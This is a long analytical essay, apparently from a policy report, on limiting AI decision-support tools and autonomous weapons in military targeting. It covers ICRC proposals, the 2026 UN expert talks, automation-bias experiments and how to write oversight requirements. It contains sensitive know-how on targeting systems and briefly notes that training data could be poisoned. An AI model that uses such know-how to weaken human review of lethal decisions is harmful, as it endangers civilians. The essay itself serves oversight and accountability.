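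An army might object that a ban on targeting people is inconsistent, because a weapon that attacks tanks also kills their crews, who may find it harder to surrender than soldiers on foot. This is a fair objection to the dignity argument. It is a weaker objection to the ICRC's argument, which depends on how often the weapon will misidentify what it has found. A sentry gun on a fenced, empty border strip is a harder case for the ICRC because few civilians would ever encounter it, though a wounded soldier or a refugee who has cut the fence might.

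The ICRC's ban applies to weapons that attack without further human intervention. It does not cover the invented tool, because a commander approves every strike. The ministry could therefore support the ban in full and still buy the extension.

### Allowing only targets that are military by nature

Under Additional Protocol I, an object can be a military objective because of its nature, location, purpose or use. A tank is military by nature. A hill or a bridge may become an objective because of where it stands, a half-built warehouse because of what the enemy intends to do with it, and a school because fighters are firing from its windows. In each case, the attacker must also expect a definite military advantage from the attack.

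The ICRC wants to restrict autonomous weapons to objectives that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships, because other objects can stop being military objectives while the weapon is still searching. It gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then goes back to carrying passengers. A better camera would not detect this change, because the bus looks the same in both uses.

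This limit would fit much of current practice. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by AWS*, notes that armed forces have so far used autonomous weapons mainly against targets such as enemy missiles and military aircraft, in places with few civilians. He expects advances in AI and sensors to expand both the range of targets and the places where these weapons are used.

The rule would restrict an army more when it fights an armed group than when it fights another regular army. A regular army owns many objects that are military by nature, while an armed group may own a few launchers and otherwise use pickup trucks and rented flats. Against such a group, an army that followed the rule would have to rely on people to find most of its targets. The ICRC would presumably regard this as the purpose of the rule, because civilians also use pickup trucks and flats.

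If the ministry applied the same limit to its decision-support tool, most of the buildings would be excluded. A purpose-built bunker would still qualify, but a flat that the group uses as a command post would not. That seems too strict for software that only makes suggestions, as long as someone checks on the day of the attack whether the flat is still a command post.

### Who checks the target, and when

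In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, disputes the reasoning behind the ICRC's limits. The law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets, and Sari divides this duty into four tasks: gathering information, assessing how reliable it is, deciding whether the target is lawful, and confirming that this particular object is the one they mean to attack. Even if attackers know that rocket launchers are lawful targets, someone or something still has to establish that the object on the sensor is a launcher "rather than an ice-cream van".

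People can finish all four tasks before launch if a person picks the target, but not if an autonomous weapon does. Sari's example is the Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles over an area and searches for radar signals. Before launch, people have decided that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets, stored the signals of known types and set how closely a detected signal must match them. Nobody has checked the individual radar that the Harpy will attack, because nobody knows yet which one it will be. The Harpy makes that check after launch, and breaks off the attack if the radar stops transmitting.

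The ICRC holds that people cannot delegate legal determinations to a machine. It therefore wants users to be satisfied, when they activate a weapon, that every strike it might make will be lawful, throughout the area and for the whole period of operation. Sari objects that some of these determinations only become possible after launch, so requiring people to make them all would make every autonomous weapon unlawful, even though the ICRC proposes to ban only some.

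Sari is probably right that part of the checking happens inside the weapon, but that doesn't mean the weapon can check every kind of target. Detecting an active radar of a known hostile type nearly settles whether the target is lawful, while detecting a man walking quickly away from a launch site does not. Sari lists three ways to deal with legal questions that arise after launch. The weapon can hand control back to a person, which is slow. It can make the assessment itself, although he accepts that current systems cannot weigh civilian harm against military advantage. Or engineers can program it to break off whenever a question exceeds its abilities, which a weapon looking for individual fighters in a town would have to do almost every time.

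His analysis also shows an advantage of the invented tool, which is that the reviewer and the commander can complete all four tasks before anyone fires, if they have the evidence and the time.

### Nominating people only after independent identification

A ministry that wants help finding fighters but doesn't trust software to identify them could allow the tool to nominate a person only after analysts have identified that person from evidence the tool did not produce. Existing military manuals also emphasize identifying the individual. Sari points out that Norway's requires those planning an attack to locate "the right person", and that Denmark's extends verification to anything that provides information about the specific individual.

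The rule should require people to identify a target before they consult the tool, and to record the time and the evidence. If analysts identify a rocket commander from a captured document and two witnesses, and then ask the tool where his car has been, the software is helping to find someone whom people have already judged to be a lawful target. If the tool produces the name first, the analyst asked to confirm it starts with a score of, say, 87 on the screen and may look for reasons to agree with it.

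It can also be hard to notice that sources are not independent. An analyst may cite an informant, a police file and a phone intercept as evidence against the mechanic. If the police opened the file because of the intercept, and the informant only repeated what the police had told him, the analyst has only one piece of evidence, the intercept. A reviewer can ask where each item came from, but in wartime there may be nobody left who knows.

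The intelligence staff will object to the rule because it removes most of the tool's benefit to them, which was finding members nobody had heard of. But the tool would also do the most harm when used this way, because fighters are a small minority in any town and even a low error rate can fill a list with civilians.

### Relying on existing law alone

Russia, the United States and Turkey all oppose a new binding treaty. The US and Russian governments argue that existing law already covers these weapons. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records a September 2026 session in which Russia gave its reasons. Russia said that humanitarian law applies in full to weapons that use AI, that it had heard no convincing argument for preventive bans, and that the weapons could reduce harm in war. It accepts that human control is important but wants each state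 to decide its form.

Turkey told the United Nations meeting of experts on 4 September, hours before they adopted their report, that it was willing to accept the text as a technical reference that created no new obligations. In its view, references to human judgement and control do not require constant direct control over a weapon in every phase of its use. Turkey considers that a weapon may act on its own, for example to navigate or protect itself, within limits a person has authorised in advance. It also said that nothing in the text should hinder legitimate research and industry or oblige anyone to share source code or training data.

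Relying on existing law has some merit because it already forbids indiscriminate weapons and attacks on civilians, and it binds states that would never join a new treaty. If the main producers ignored a ban, the most capable weapons could remain outside it.

Turkey's statement, however, also shows a weakness in the argument. Turkey has not joined Additional Protocol I, and it declined to accept that the report's formulations reflect customary law binding on everyone. Two allies can therefore both promise to obey existing law but mean different duties. Austria warned in the September session that many different national approaches could undermine the law. The rules also leave the ministry much to decide. A duty to do everything "feasible" to verify a target does not settle whether the ministry should buy a tool that flags people. A lawyer who first sees that question when 300 nominations are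 waiting is poorly placed to answer it.

### A moratorium on AI in targeting decisions

Human Rights Watch has proposed a moratorium on any use of AI as a basis for targeting decisions until safeguards are in place. It would therefore cover decision-support systems, which the proposed bans on autonomous weapons would not. In the invented case, the moratorium would halt the whole purchase, including the function that flags launchers.

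The best reason for such a broad pause is that armies are already using these tools in war, while governments have barely begun to agree on what proper human review involves. If human approval has become a formality, banning only weapons that don't require it will miss much of the problem.

But the war would go on during the moratorium. Analysts would search the video unaided and might miss both the launcher and the family in the next building. The wording would also be hard to apply. Software that sharpens a blurred image affects the decision to attack, but it isn't clear whether that makes it a "basis" for the decision. It also isn't clear who would decide that the safeguards were good enough. A government that has just lost soldiers to rocket fire is unlikely to wait until these questions are settled.

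A single ministry could apply the idea more narrowly, with a better chance of success. It could buy the tool to nominate vehicles and buildings as targets, and postpone extending it to people until tests show that reviewers reliably reject wrong nominations. Postponing a capability is much easier than withdrawing one that the army uses every day.

### The limits in the UN text

The experts in Geneva spent three years working through drafts of what they called "elements of an instrument", a phrase that left open whether the instrument would be binding. One draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) of 18 December 2025, lists detailed measures for keeping people in control of an autonomous weapon (LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapons systems). The report that the experts finally adopted differs from this draft, so the wording discussed here is only the draft's.

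Four of its limits work together. States should restrict the types of target, the duration of the operation, the area it covers and the number of attacks that the weapon can make on its own. Imagine a munition that searches for rocket launchers:

- A limit on target types keeps the weapon to things that its sensors can tell apart from civilian objects. "Tracked launchers" would be a better category than "trucks near a launch site".
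- A limit on duration matters because the commander's knowledge goes out of date. The road may be empty at six in the morning and full of children at eight.
- A limit on area keeps the search to ground that somebody has actually looked at. Doubling the radius gives the commander four times as much ground to know about.
- A limit on the number of attacks contains a repeated error. If the weapon mistakes milk tankers for launchers, a limit of one attack gives people the chance to find out before it hits a second tanker.

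These limits predate 2025. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* covers an earlier text in which the experts called for limits on targets, duration and scope. *Target profiles* (2020), by the British disarmament group Article 36, argued that users must control the time, duration and location of any use. No version gives numbers, so a state could allow a weapon to search for 30 minutes or for three days and claim to have limited its duration. A ministry would therefore have to add its own figures.

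Under the draft, states should also ensure that a system cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning during the operation. Otherwise, a commander could authorise an attack on launchers and the weapon could start identifying any long truck as a launcher. The word "significantly" is open to dispute, because a change that is small on the map could still endanger civilians. For example, a system that shifts its own search area 200 metres to follow a road might bring a clinic into that area.

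The draft also says states should ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it has a mechanism for destroying, deactivating or neutralising itself. Allowing either one alone is a serious gap, because a munition that destroys itself after six hours would satisfy the wording even if nobody could recall it before then. A buyer who wants people to be able to stop an attack should require a working recall command as well as a timer, and should ask what happens when the enemy jams the radio link.

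### What states removed from it

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The Chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, stopped the clock that evening to allow more time, and the meeting ended in the early hours of the 5th. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

According to the Chair's later presentation to the United Nations, the report characterises lethal autonomous weapons, confirms that humanitarian law applies to them, requires human judgement and control, and specifies how people exercise both. It also includes measures on reducing risk over the life of a weapon and on responsibility and accountability.

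The characterisation depends on what a system can do. The Chair recorded on 4 September that the experts had considered wording based on the purpose a system was designed for, but had not adopted it. If personnel send a weapon against a particular enemy formation, they have selected the targets themselves, but if they tell it to attack any tank it finds in a valley, the weapon selects the targets and falls within the characterisation. A supplier might offer to link the ministry's tool to a munition, with an automatic mode that the army promises never to use. On the Chair's reading, the linked system would probably fall within the characterisation despite that promise.

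The December draft contained a paragraph prohibiting states from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that could not be used lawfully, but the Chair later removed it. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explained on 3 September that some delegations had rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty. He feared that "should" would weaken states' existing obligations, so he left the paragraph for possible future negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion, and Armenia wanted the text to address the risks of transferring such weapons.

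The December draft limited targets to "military objects", which the ICRC takes to mean objectives that are military by nature. By July that limit was gone, and the Chair gave no reason when he went through the text in September. The July draft also had no ban on targeting people.

The text was cut further at the end of the talks. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The final version does not mention design and development or ethical considerations. Human Rights Watch adds that the text now covers humanitarian law instead of all international law, though the Chair's summary uses the slightly wider phrase "international law applicable in armed conflict".

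The references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability were also removed. The Chair had tried to keep the paragraph containing them. On 3 September he acknowledged that some delegations did not consider its terms to be agreed language in humanitarian law or to have a shared meaning, and he added text clarifying them. A requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects remained.

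This cut may be the most damaging one for anyone writing a standard. Sari's case for letting a weapon verify its own targets depended on these four qualities. He would let people delegate a task to a machine only if they can anticipate how it will perform and account afterwards for what it did. A ministry that relies on his argument now has to put the requirements in its own specification, because the UN text doesn't include them.

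Supporters accepted the weaker version as a starting point. Switzerland had called the draft of 3 September a minimum basis, and Austria said after the adoption that the outcome was well below its expectations but no small achievement. By then 76 states supported negotiations on a binding treaty, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties.

### The November 2026 conference

The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) met in Geneva from 16 November for the Review Conference, which they hold every five years. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the parties begin negotiations. Human Rights Watch and its partners wanted a one-year mandate for a protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others. The CCW works by consensus, so any one party could block the negotiations or the mandate.

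The conference ended early on 21 November with a two-year mandate for the experts to elaborate an instrument and recommend its legal nature. Anews reports that a binding protocol remains possible. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* quotes the conference president as saying that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". The United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement.

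Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC said it regretted a missed opportunity. Stop Killer Robots criticized the "watered-down mandate", and activists quoted by NPR blamed military powers such as Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language.

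The ICRC also reminded governments of a resolution that the UN General Assembly's First Committee had approved in October. The ICRC described it as a call by 163 states to negotiate an instrument on autonomous weapons. This resolution is separate from the Korean and Dutch one on military AI in general. It shows how much support a treaty has, but a General Assembly vote cannot override a single state's objection in the Geneva talks. Even if the experts agree on an instrument by 2028, it will cover autonomous weapons and probably not a tool like the ministry's, so the ministry has to set its own limits.

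### Choosing a rule for the invented tool

The options differ widely. The system might nominate a rocket launcher on a road outside the town, a flat that the armed group is using as a command post with families living above it, or the mechanic.

| Rule | Launcher | Flat used as a command post | Mechanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on autonomous attacks on people | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, because a commander approves the strike |
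| Only targets that are military by nature | Allowed | Excluded | Excluded |
| People only after independent identification | Allowed | Allowed | Excluded, unless analysts had already identified him as a fighter without the tool |
| Existing law alone | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, though attackers must do everything feasible to verify him |
| Moratorium on AI as a basis for targeting | Paused | Paused | Paused |

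"Allowed" here means only that the tool may submit the nomination to a reviewer. The commander would still have to consider the families above the command post, and might well refuse the strike.

The ministry should approve the tool for vehicles and buildings and reject the extension as the intelligence staff have proposed it. It would give up some real military benefit, since a few fighters whom the software might have found will stay hidden. Against that, the staff are asking the tool to judge a status that its sensors cannot observe, in a town where nearly everyone is a civilian. The ministry could write the decision into the plan like this:

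> The army may use the system to flag vehicles and buildings as possible military objectives. It may not use the system to score, rank or label people, or to flag a vehicle or building because of who uses it. If analysts have already identified a person as a lawful target, from recorded evidence that the system did not produce, they may use the system to help locate that person. Any wider use requires a new decision by the minister.

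The clause about who uses a building is meant to stop the staff from getting their extension by another route. If the tool learns that flats visited by certain phones are "possible command posts", it will soon be flagging the homes of suspected members. The army will then be selecting people, even though its records list buildings. The mechanic's garage would be an early candidate, since two of the rocket crew take their family cars there. An inspector can check for this by looking at which data produced each building's flag. If most of the flags rest on the movements of particular people, and few on weapons, radio equipment or fortifications, the army is already using the tool to target people.

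## How well people catch a machine's errors

The ministry's tool will sometimes flag a farmer's truck as a rocket launcher, and the farmer's life depends on the reviewer or the commander noticing the mistake. Nearly every standard for decision-support systems relies on this check. Experiments suggest that people can catch a good share of a machine's mistakes if they know the task and can check the answer for themselves. When they can't check, they often accept the machine's advice, even when it is random.

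### Errors in both directions

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A reviewer makes an error of commission by approving the farmer's truck as a target because the software flagged it. An analyst makes an error of omission by missing a launcher in the drone video because the software raised no alert. Errors of omission can also endanger civilians, since staff who are used to warnings about people near a target may assume nobody is there when no warning appears. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) draw this distinction in *What is Human in Judgment?* and acknowledge that their experiment could only measure errors of commission.

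Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject good advice from software and rely on one's own judgement instead. According to *Demographic influences on trust in artificial intelligence across cognitive domains*, people often develop it after seeing software make a mistake, even if the software is more accurate than they are on average. It can be just as deadly. In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its identification and relied on their own mistaken judgement.

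Reviewers can also miss errors without having any strong opinion of the machine. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review in which the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey traced over-reliance on machines in aviation, medicine and the military to the way people divide their limited attention. People are especially likely to skip their own checks when they have a lot else to think about. A reviewer who found the last sixty nominations fine and is distracted by a ringing phone may therefore approve the farmer's truck without checking it.

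### How researchers count the errors

Suppose a test team gives a reviewer 200 nominations, and knows that 20 of them are wrong:

| | Reviewer approves | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 180 correct nominations | 162 | 18 |
| 20 wrong nominations | 6 | 14 |

*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) gives simple formulas for two kinds of operator error. Misuse is the share of the machine's wrong calls that the operator accepts, and disuse is the share of its correct calls that the operator rejects. An operator who accepts 6 of 20 wrong calls and rejects 18 of 180 correct ones has a misuse rate of 30% and a disuse rate of 10%. A test should report the two rates separately, because overall accuracy can hide missed errors. This operator is right in 176 of 200 cases, or 88%, while one who approved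 everything without looking would be right in 90% and catch none of the machine's errors.

Other researchers use signal detection theory, which measures people's ability to tell right cases from wrong ones separately from their readiness to say yes. H is the share of correct nominations that the reviewer approves (0.9 here), and F is the share of wrong ones (0.3). The function z converts each proportion into a distance, in standard deviations, from the middle of a normal curve. The measure of ability is d′ = z(H) − z(F), which is about 1.8 here. A d′ of zero would mean that the reviewer cannot tell correct nominations from wrong ones, and 3 is close to perfect. The measure of readiness is c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], which is about −0.4. A negative c means that the reviewer leans towards approving.

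An order to be more sceptical may change c, the reviewer's bias towards accepting or rejecting targets, without changing d′, the reviewer's ability to tell farmers from launchers. The reviewer would then save more farmers but also reject more real launchers. To improve d′, the army has to give reviewers better evidence or improve their skill.

Testers can also record whether reviewers look at the evidence. In *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures*, participants worked with a simulated system that searched satellite data for troops. They could choose to open the data behind each classification.

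### The Patriot shootdowns

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot air-defence missiles hit two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and killed three airmen. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes both accidents as a cascade of machine and human failures. The cascade began with faults in the automated tracking and in the system that should distinguish friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. Established practice favoured the automated settings, which made these faults more dangerous. The paper does not specify how much the crews' training contributed.

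These causes need different remedies, since teaching operators about automation bias would do little to fix a bad default setting. If an army's procedures tell a crew to trust the machine, a crew that fires on its advice is following instructions, whatever its own biases. Kahn and colleagues make the same point about newer systems, and say responsibility then lies with the senior officers who set the procedures.

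### Identifying aircraft with a machine's advice

Horowitz and Kahn ran an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their shape, and practised five times with feedback. They then had 10 or 7 seconds to classify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, they received advice from an AI or a human analyst after their first answer, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

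Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. Horowitz and Kahn estimated that people with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched 20% of the time when the advice came from an AI. The rate peaked at 25% among those who knew somewhat more and fell to 16% among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about what AI can do.

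However, changing an answer is not necessarily a mistake. The average participant got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing lose little by taking advice. The study is good evidence of who relies on AI, but weaker evidence of how often a trained reviewer would miss an error.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues followed up the earlier study with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier sample who were of similar age and had attended university. The cadets got 77% of practice rounds right, and the comparison group got 52%. In the easier rounds, participants could check each aircraft against a guide. Cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9% of all counted rounds of this kind, including those in which the AI was right, and the comparison group did so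 in 9.0%. After adjusting for practice scores and other differences, Kahn and colleagues estimate that cadets followed the AI 8.3% of the time when it was wrong, and the comparison group 18.2%.

This is encouraging, but Kahn and colleagues accept that they cannot prove training made the difference. The public had answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The cadets were also identifying aircraft from a few clear features, which is easier than judging whether a building is a command post.

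Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%, and conclude that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias. That conclusion looks doubtful because the count may include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant. They say they counted only advice that contradicted the participant's first answer, but they counted 516 cadet rounds, close to the roughly 524 easy rounds (236 × 5 × 4/9) in which cadets should have received AI advice, whether or not it agreed with their first answer. They also counted advice as followed only if the participant switched to it. If rounds with agreement were included, a cadet who was right from the start and kept the answer would be counted as averse to algorithms.

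### Simulated decisions to kill

A year before the West Point study, *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reported much heavier reliance on a machine. The researchers tested 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online, and reminded them that mistakes could kill children. Participants saw eight images in quick succession, each with a symbol for enemies or for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to recall which it had carried. A robot gave a randomly chosen opinion, and participants answered again before deciding whether to fire a missile.

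When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases in the laboratory and 67.3% online. Their accuracy fell from an initial 72.1% to 53.8% in the laboratory, and from 65.0% to 41.3% online, which is worse than chance. The robot's appearance made little difference. Participants changed their minds in 67.9% of disagreements with a talking humanoid and 65.1% of disagreements with a plain machine with a text box.

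The task made it fairly reasonable to defer to the robot. Participants could study the image for as long as they liked, but nothing in it would settle the question, and nobody told them whether they or the robot had been right. Holbrook and colleagues say that the task bears no resemblance to real military procedures, but a reviewer who sees a score without the data behind it is in a somewhat similar position. The West Point cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide, which may explain much of the gap between the two results.

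A more recent study, *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026), used a task in which people could look for evidence themselves. The study, by Lancaster University and Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, asked 295 online participants to judge whether 80 faces were real or synthetic. Each face came with guidance said to come from an AI or a human, and half of the guidance was wrong. On average, participants agreed with 30.3 of the 40 correct suggestions and 17.3 of the 40 wrong ones, with no significant difference between AI and human guidance.

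Pearson and colleagues conclude that people used the guidance strategically, following it when it was useful, which seems too generous to them. In an earlier study, people without guidance classified about 67% of these faces correctly. Pearson's participants got 76% right with correct guidance and 57% with wrong guidance. So the guidance shifted accuracy by roughly ten points in either direction, and the gains and losses cancelled out because half of the guidance was wrong.

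Participants also judged their own reliance poorly. Those who said they had always used the guidance agreed with it for only about 50 of the 80 faces. Inspectors shouldn't put much weight on reviewers' own accounts of how much they rely on the tool.

### When the machine is nearly always right

In all of these experiments the advice was wrong about half the time. No army would knowingly field such an inaccurate tool, so real reviewers will see long runs of correct nominations, which may make them worse at catching errors. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

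More accurate software can be safer for civilians even if reviewers catch a smaller share of its errors. If 10 of every 100 target nominations are wrong and reviewers catch 80% of the errors, two wrong nominations get through. If one in 100 is wrong and reviewers catch only 20% of the errors, 0.8 per 100 get through on average. But the reviewers contribute very little in the second case, and if the enemy changes its tactics and the software's error rate rises, they may no longer be in the habit of checking.

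Smith and colleagues studied how 36 active-duty US personnel, all trained to look for threats in sonar scans of the sea floor, cope with long searches for rare targets. In real missions, operators may search an entire dataset and find nothing. Earlier research shows that people give up searching sooner when targets are rare, and may also stop once they have found one. Participants did four searches of up to three hours each while staying awake for more than 24 hours. In three of the searches, software circled possible targets, sometimes wrongly.

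Participants using the software stayed accurate as they grew tired, but their confidence became a worse guide to whether they were right. This matters because commanders use operators' confidence ratings to decide what to send to confirm or destroy a threat. The experiment can't show that the software protected tired operators from mistakes, since nobody searched without it late at night. The operators were also looking for rare threats, while a reviewer of nominations looks for rare mistakes. The two tasks probably have a lot in common, but researchers should test that.

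A tool that raises too many false alarms can also lose its operators' trust. Smith and colleagues cite research in which operators of simulated drones became less responsive to alerts after many proved false. In another study, operators trusted an aid less when it made mistakes on easy targets, even though it was perfect on hard ones. If the ministry's tool keeps flagging obvious milk tankers, reviewers may start dismissing the real launchers it flags as well.

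### Advice from language models

The experiments with aircraft, robots and faces used short, prepared advice, but a language model can give a reviewer several paragraphs of reasons. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* argues that fluent explanations make advice seem more credible, and that people have little chance of judging advice on a subject they have no way of checking. Such advice is also harder to score, because a reviewer who accepts a summary of intelligence reports with nine true statements and one false one is partly right. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that complex text and conversation complicate the usual ways of measuring over-reliance.

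There is little direct evidence on how well soldiers catch errors in such text, but one field study shows how easily written advice can change their minds. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. The cadets then faced a dilemma that traded soldiers' lives against civilians'. After their adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians, 30 of the 62 changed their answer. The share was almost the same for robot and human advisers. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again.

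The adviser gave the cadets no new facts either time. The dilemma had no correct answer, so the study measures the adviser's influence on the cadets rather than their failure to catch errors. The study also had no group that answered three times without advice, and some cadets may have changed their minds simply because they had to answer again.

### Does training help?

The West Point result is the best evidence that military education might help, but the study didn't assign people to training at random. The nine-country study suggests that a short introduction to AI could increase reliance on it, because people with a little knowledge switched more often than those with almost none. Pearson and colleagues also found that people with more favourable attitudes to AI were worse at telling real faces from synthetic ones when the guidance came from an AI. A course built mostly on the supplier's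 success stories could therefore do harm.

Showing trainees the system's mistakes may make them trust it too little. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes clinicians whose trust collapsed after they saw errors, even though the system was still performing as expected. Trainees probably need to see the military system's successes and failures in realistic proportions, and to learn which kinds of target it gets wrong.

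### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they receive a recommendation, or giving it only on request. They cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which such measures reduced over-reliance. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs encourage people to think critically about the output and verify it independently.

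Participants in Holbrook's experiments gave an answer before they heard from the robot, and most still reversed it when the robot disagreed. Committing to an answer first is evidently not enough to keep people from deferring to a machine if they have no evidence to defend that answer. It does leave a record from which an investigator can see when the machine changed someone's mind.

In targeting, a nomination is already advice, because a reviewer who opens a file on a truck knows that the software picked it. To get an independent judgement, the army would have to mix in vehicles that the software had not flagged, and reviewing those would take time.

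### Showing the machine's confidence

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites several studies in which information about a model's uncertainty helped people identify unreliable advice, made them deliberate more or reduced over-reliance. In *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, people worked with two image classifiers that were both right 80% of the time, but one was better at assessing its own competence. Participants reported about 34% more trust in that one, and over-relied or under-relied on it less often. Each round of the experiment had only eight participants.

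The confidence a machine reports has to be accurate, or it will mislead people. The West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested and trained. That adviser was right no more often than the other, so the cadets were responding to a label, although Kahn and colleagues read this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. A supplier could produce the same effect by printing an unfounded "91% confidence" beside each nomination.

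### Explanations

There is only weak evidence that explanations help people catch a machine's errors. The healthcare review found two studies in which clinicians' reliance on AI did not change after designers added explanations or fitted the system into existing work. Kahn and colleagues warn that overly simple or demanding explanations can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI. *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* raises the concern that people may accept an answer because it sounds coherent, even if the reasoning is poor.

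An explanation also differs from the evidence it refers to. If the screen reads "launch rail detected on truck bed", the reviewer knows what the software concluded but not whether it was right. A sharp image of the truck bed might show that the object is an irrigation pipe. An explanation of uncertainty, such as "the object on the truck bed is partly in shadow", could be more useful because it helps reviewers decide where to look. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* compares explanations of uncertainty with explanations of the verdict.

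### More time

Fewer distractions should help, if Parasuraman and Manzey are right about attention. There is less evidence that longer deadlines alone would help. Horowitz and Kahn's participants changed their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds varied the time and also hid more of each aircraft, so the effect of time is unclear. The Belgian experiment described earlier found no effect of time on how often participants attacked, but even its longer limit of 15 seconds is far too short to call another unit or look at footage from the day before.

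Holbrook's participants could look at the final image for as long as they wanted, but they still deferred to a robot that gave random advice, because looking longer gave them no new information. The reviewer looking at the farmer's truck may have the same problem if the file contains only one cropped picture and a score. With the original video, the reviewer might be able to trace the truck back to a barn in ten extra minutes.

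## Writing the design requirements

Reviewers can only check the original video if someone has made the supplier store it and put it within their reach. Armies do this through a specification, the list of requirements that engineers build to and inspectors check against. A first draft for the ministry's tool might contain this sentence:

> The system shall support human oversight.

If a requirement says only that a system must have human oversight, a supplier could comply by putting a "confirm" button on the screen, because the requirement doesn't specify who oversees what, how thoroughly, or how anyone would notice a failure. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* finds the same vagueness in the common military requirement that an operator be "in the kill chain", the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it. That operator may have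 little information and little time.

A usable version names an actor, a function, a threshold and a test:

> Before a nomination reaches the commander, a reviewer shall identify the object from the original imagery and record the identification in writing. The software shall open that imagery within 10 seconds, along with any available video from the 30 minutes before the detection. It shall not forward a nomination without the reviewer's record. To test these requirements, an inspector picks 100 nominations at random. The software passes if it opens the imagery and any available video in time for at least 98 of them, and forwards none of the 100 while the reviewer's record is missing.

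This requirement is specific enough that an engineer can build to it and an inspector can fail a system that doesn't meet it. The figures are invented, but having to choose them is useful. Storing the video costs money, for example, and the ministry will find it easier to argue about that in a budget meeting than after a strike.

People can meet a precise requirement without fulfilling its purpose. The reviewer can open the video, look away for ten seconds and type "launcher" without checking what it shows. The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), a toolkit that researchers in Denmark put together with 49 specialists, warns of staff working through a checklist of legal and ethical rules "instrumentalised in support of delivery", meaning used to get the product delivered. Drafters should therefore ask how a supplier or a unit in a hurry could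 appear to meet each requirement without fulfilling its purpose.

### Lawful and relevant data

Suppose the supplier trained its recognition software on another army's photographs of launchers on a desert range, but the ministry's town has tree-lined roads and farmers carrying irrigation pipes, which the software could mistake for launchers. The AutoPractices Project advises against assuming that a system trained mainly on one region will work in another. It asks developers to record what the data covers, including any bias by region, gender, ethnicity or age. It also asks them to record where the data came from, who selected and labelled it, and whether an enemy could have poisoned it by planting misleading examples.

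The data must also be lawful to hold. The tool needs to recognise military radio transmissions, but it can find a launcher without personal phone records or face images. The ministry can therefore keep both out of the system, which also makes it harder for the staff to revive their plan to score people.

Good local data is slow to collect because launchers are rare and hidden, and the people who label the images have to know farm machinery as well as weapons. A supplier under pressure may instead deliver a 200-page annex on data quality that nobody reads. The toolkit addresses this risk by recommending that organisations make sure people read and understand the documentation. An inspector can check this by asking reviewers which local vehicles the software tends to mistake for launchers.

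Even if a system's data is good at first, its quality can decline during use. The AutoPractices Project notes that systems may go through "tiny AI lifecycles" in the field as they collect new data and retrain. If the tool retrains on its own results, errors in damage assessment will carry over into new nominations. The simplest protection is to forbid any learning in operation, although the tool will then be slower to adapt to changes such as the enemy repainting its trucks.

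### Target criteria that people write

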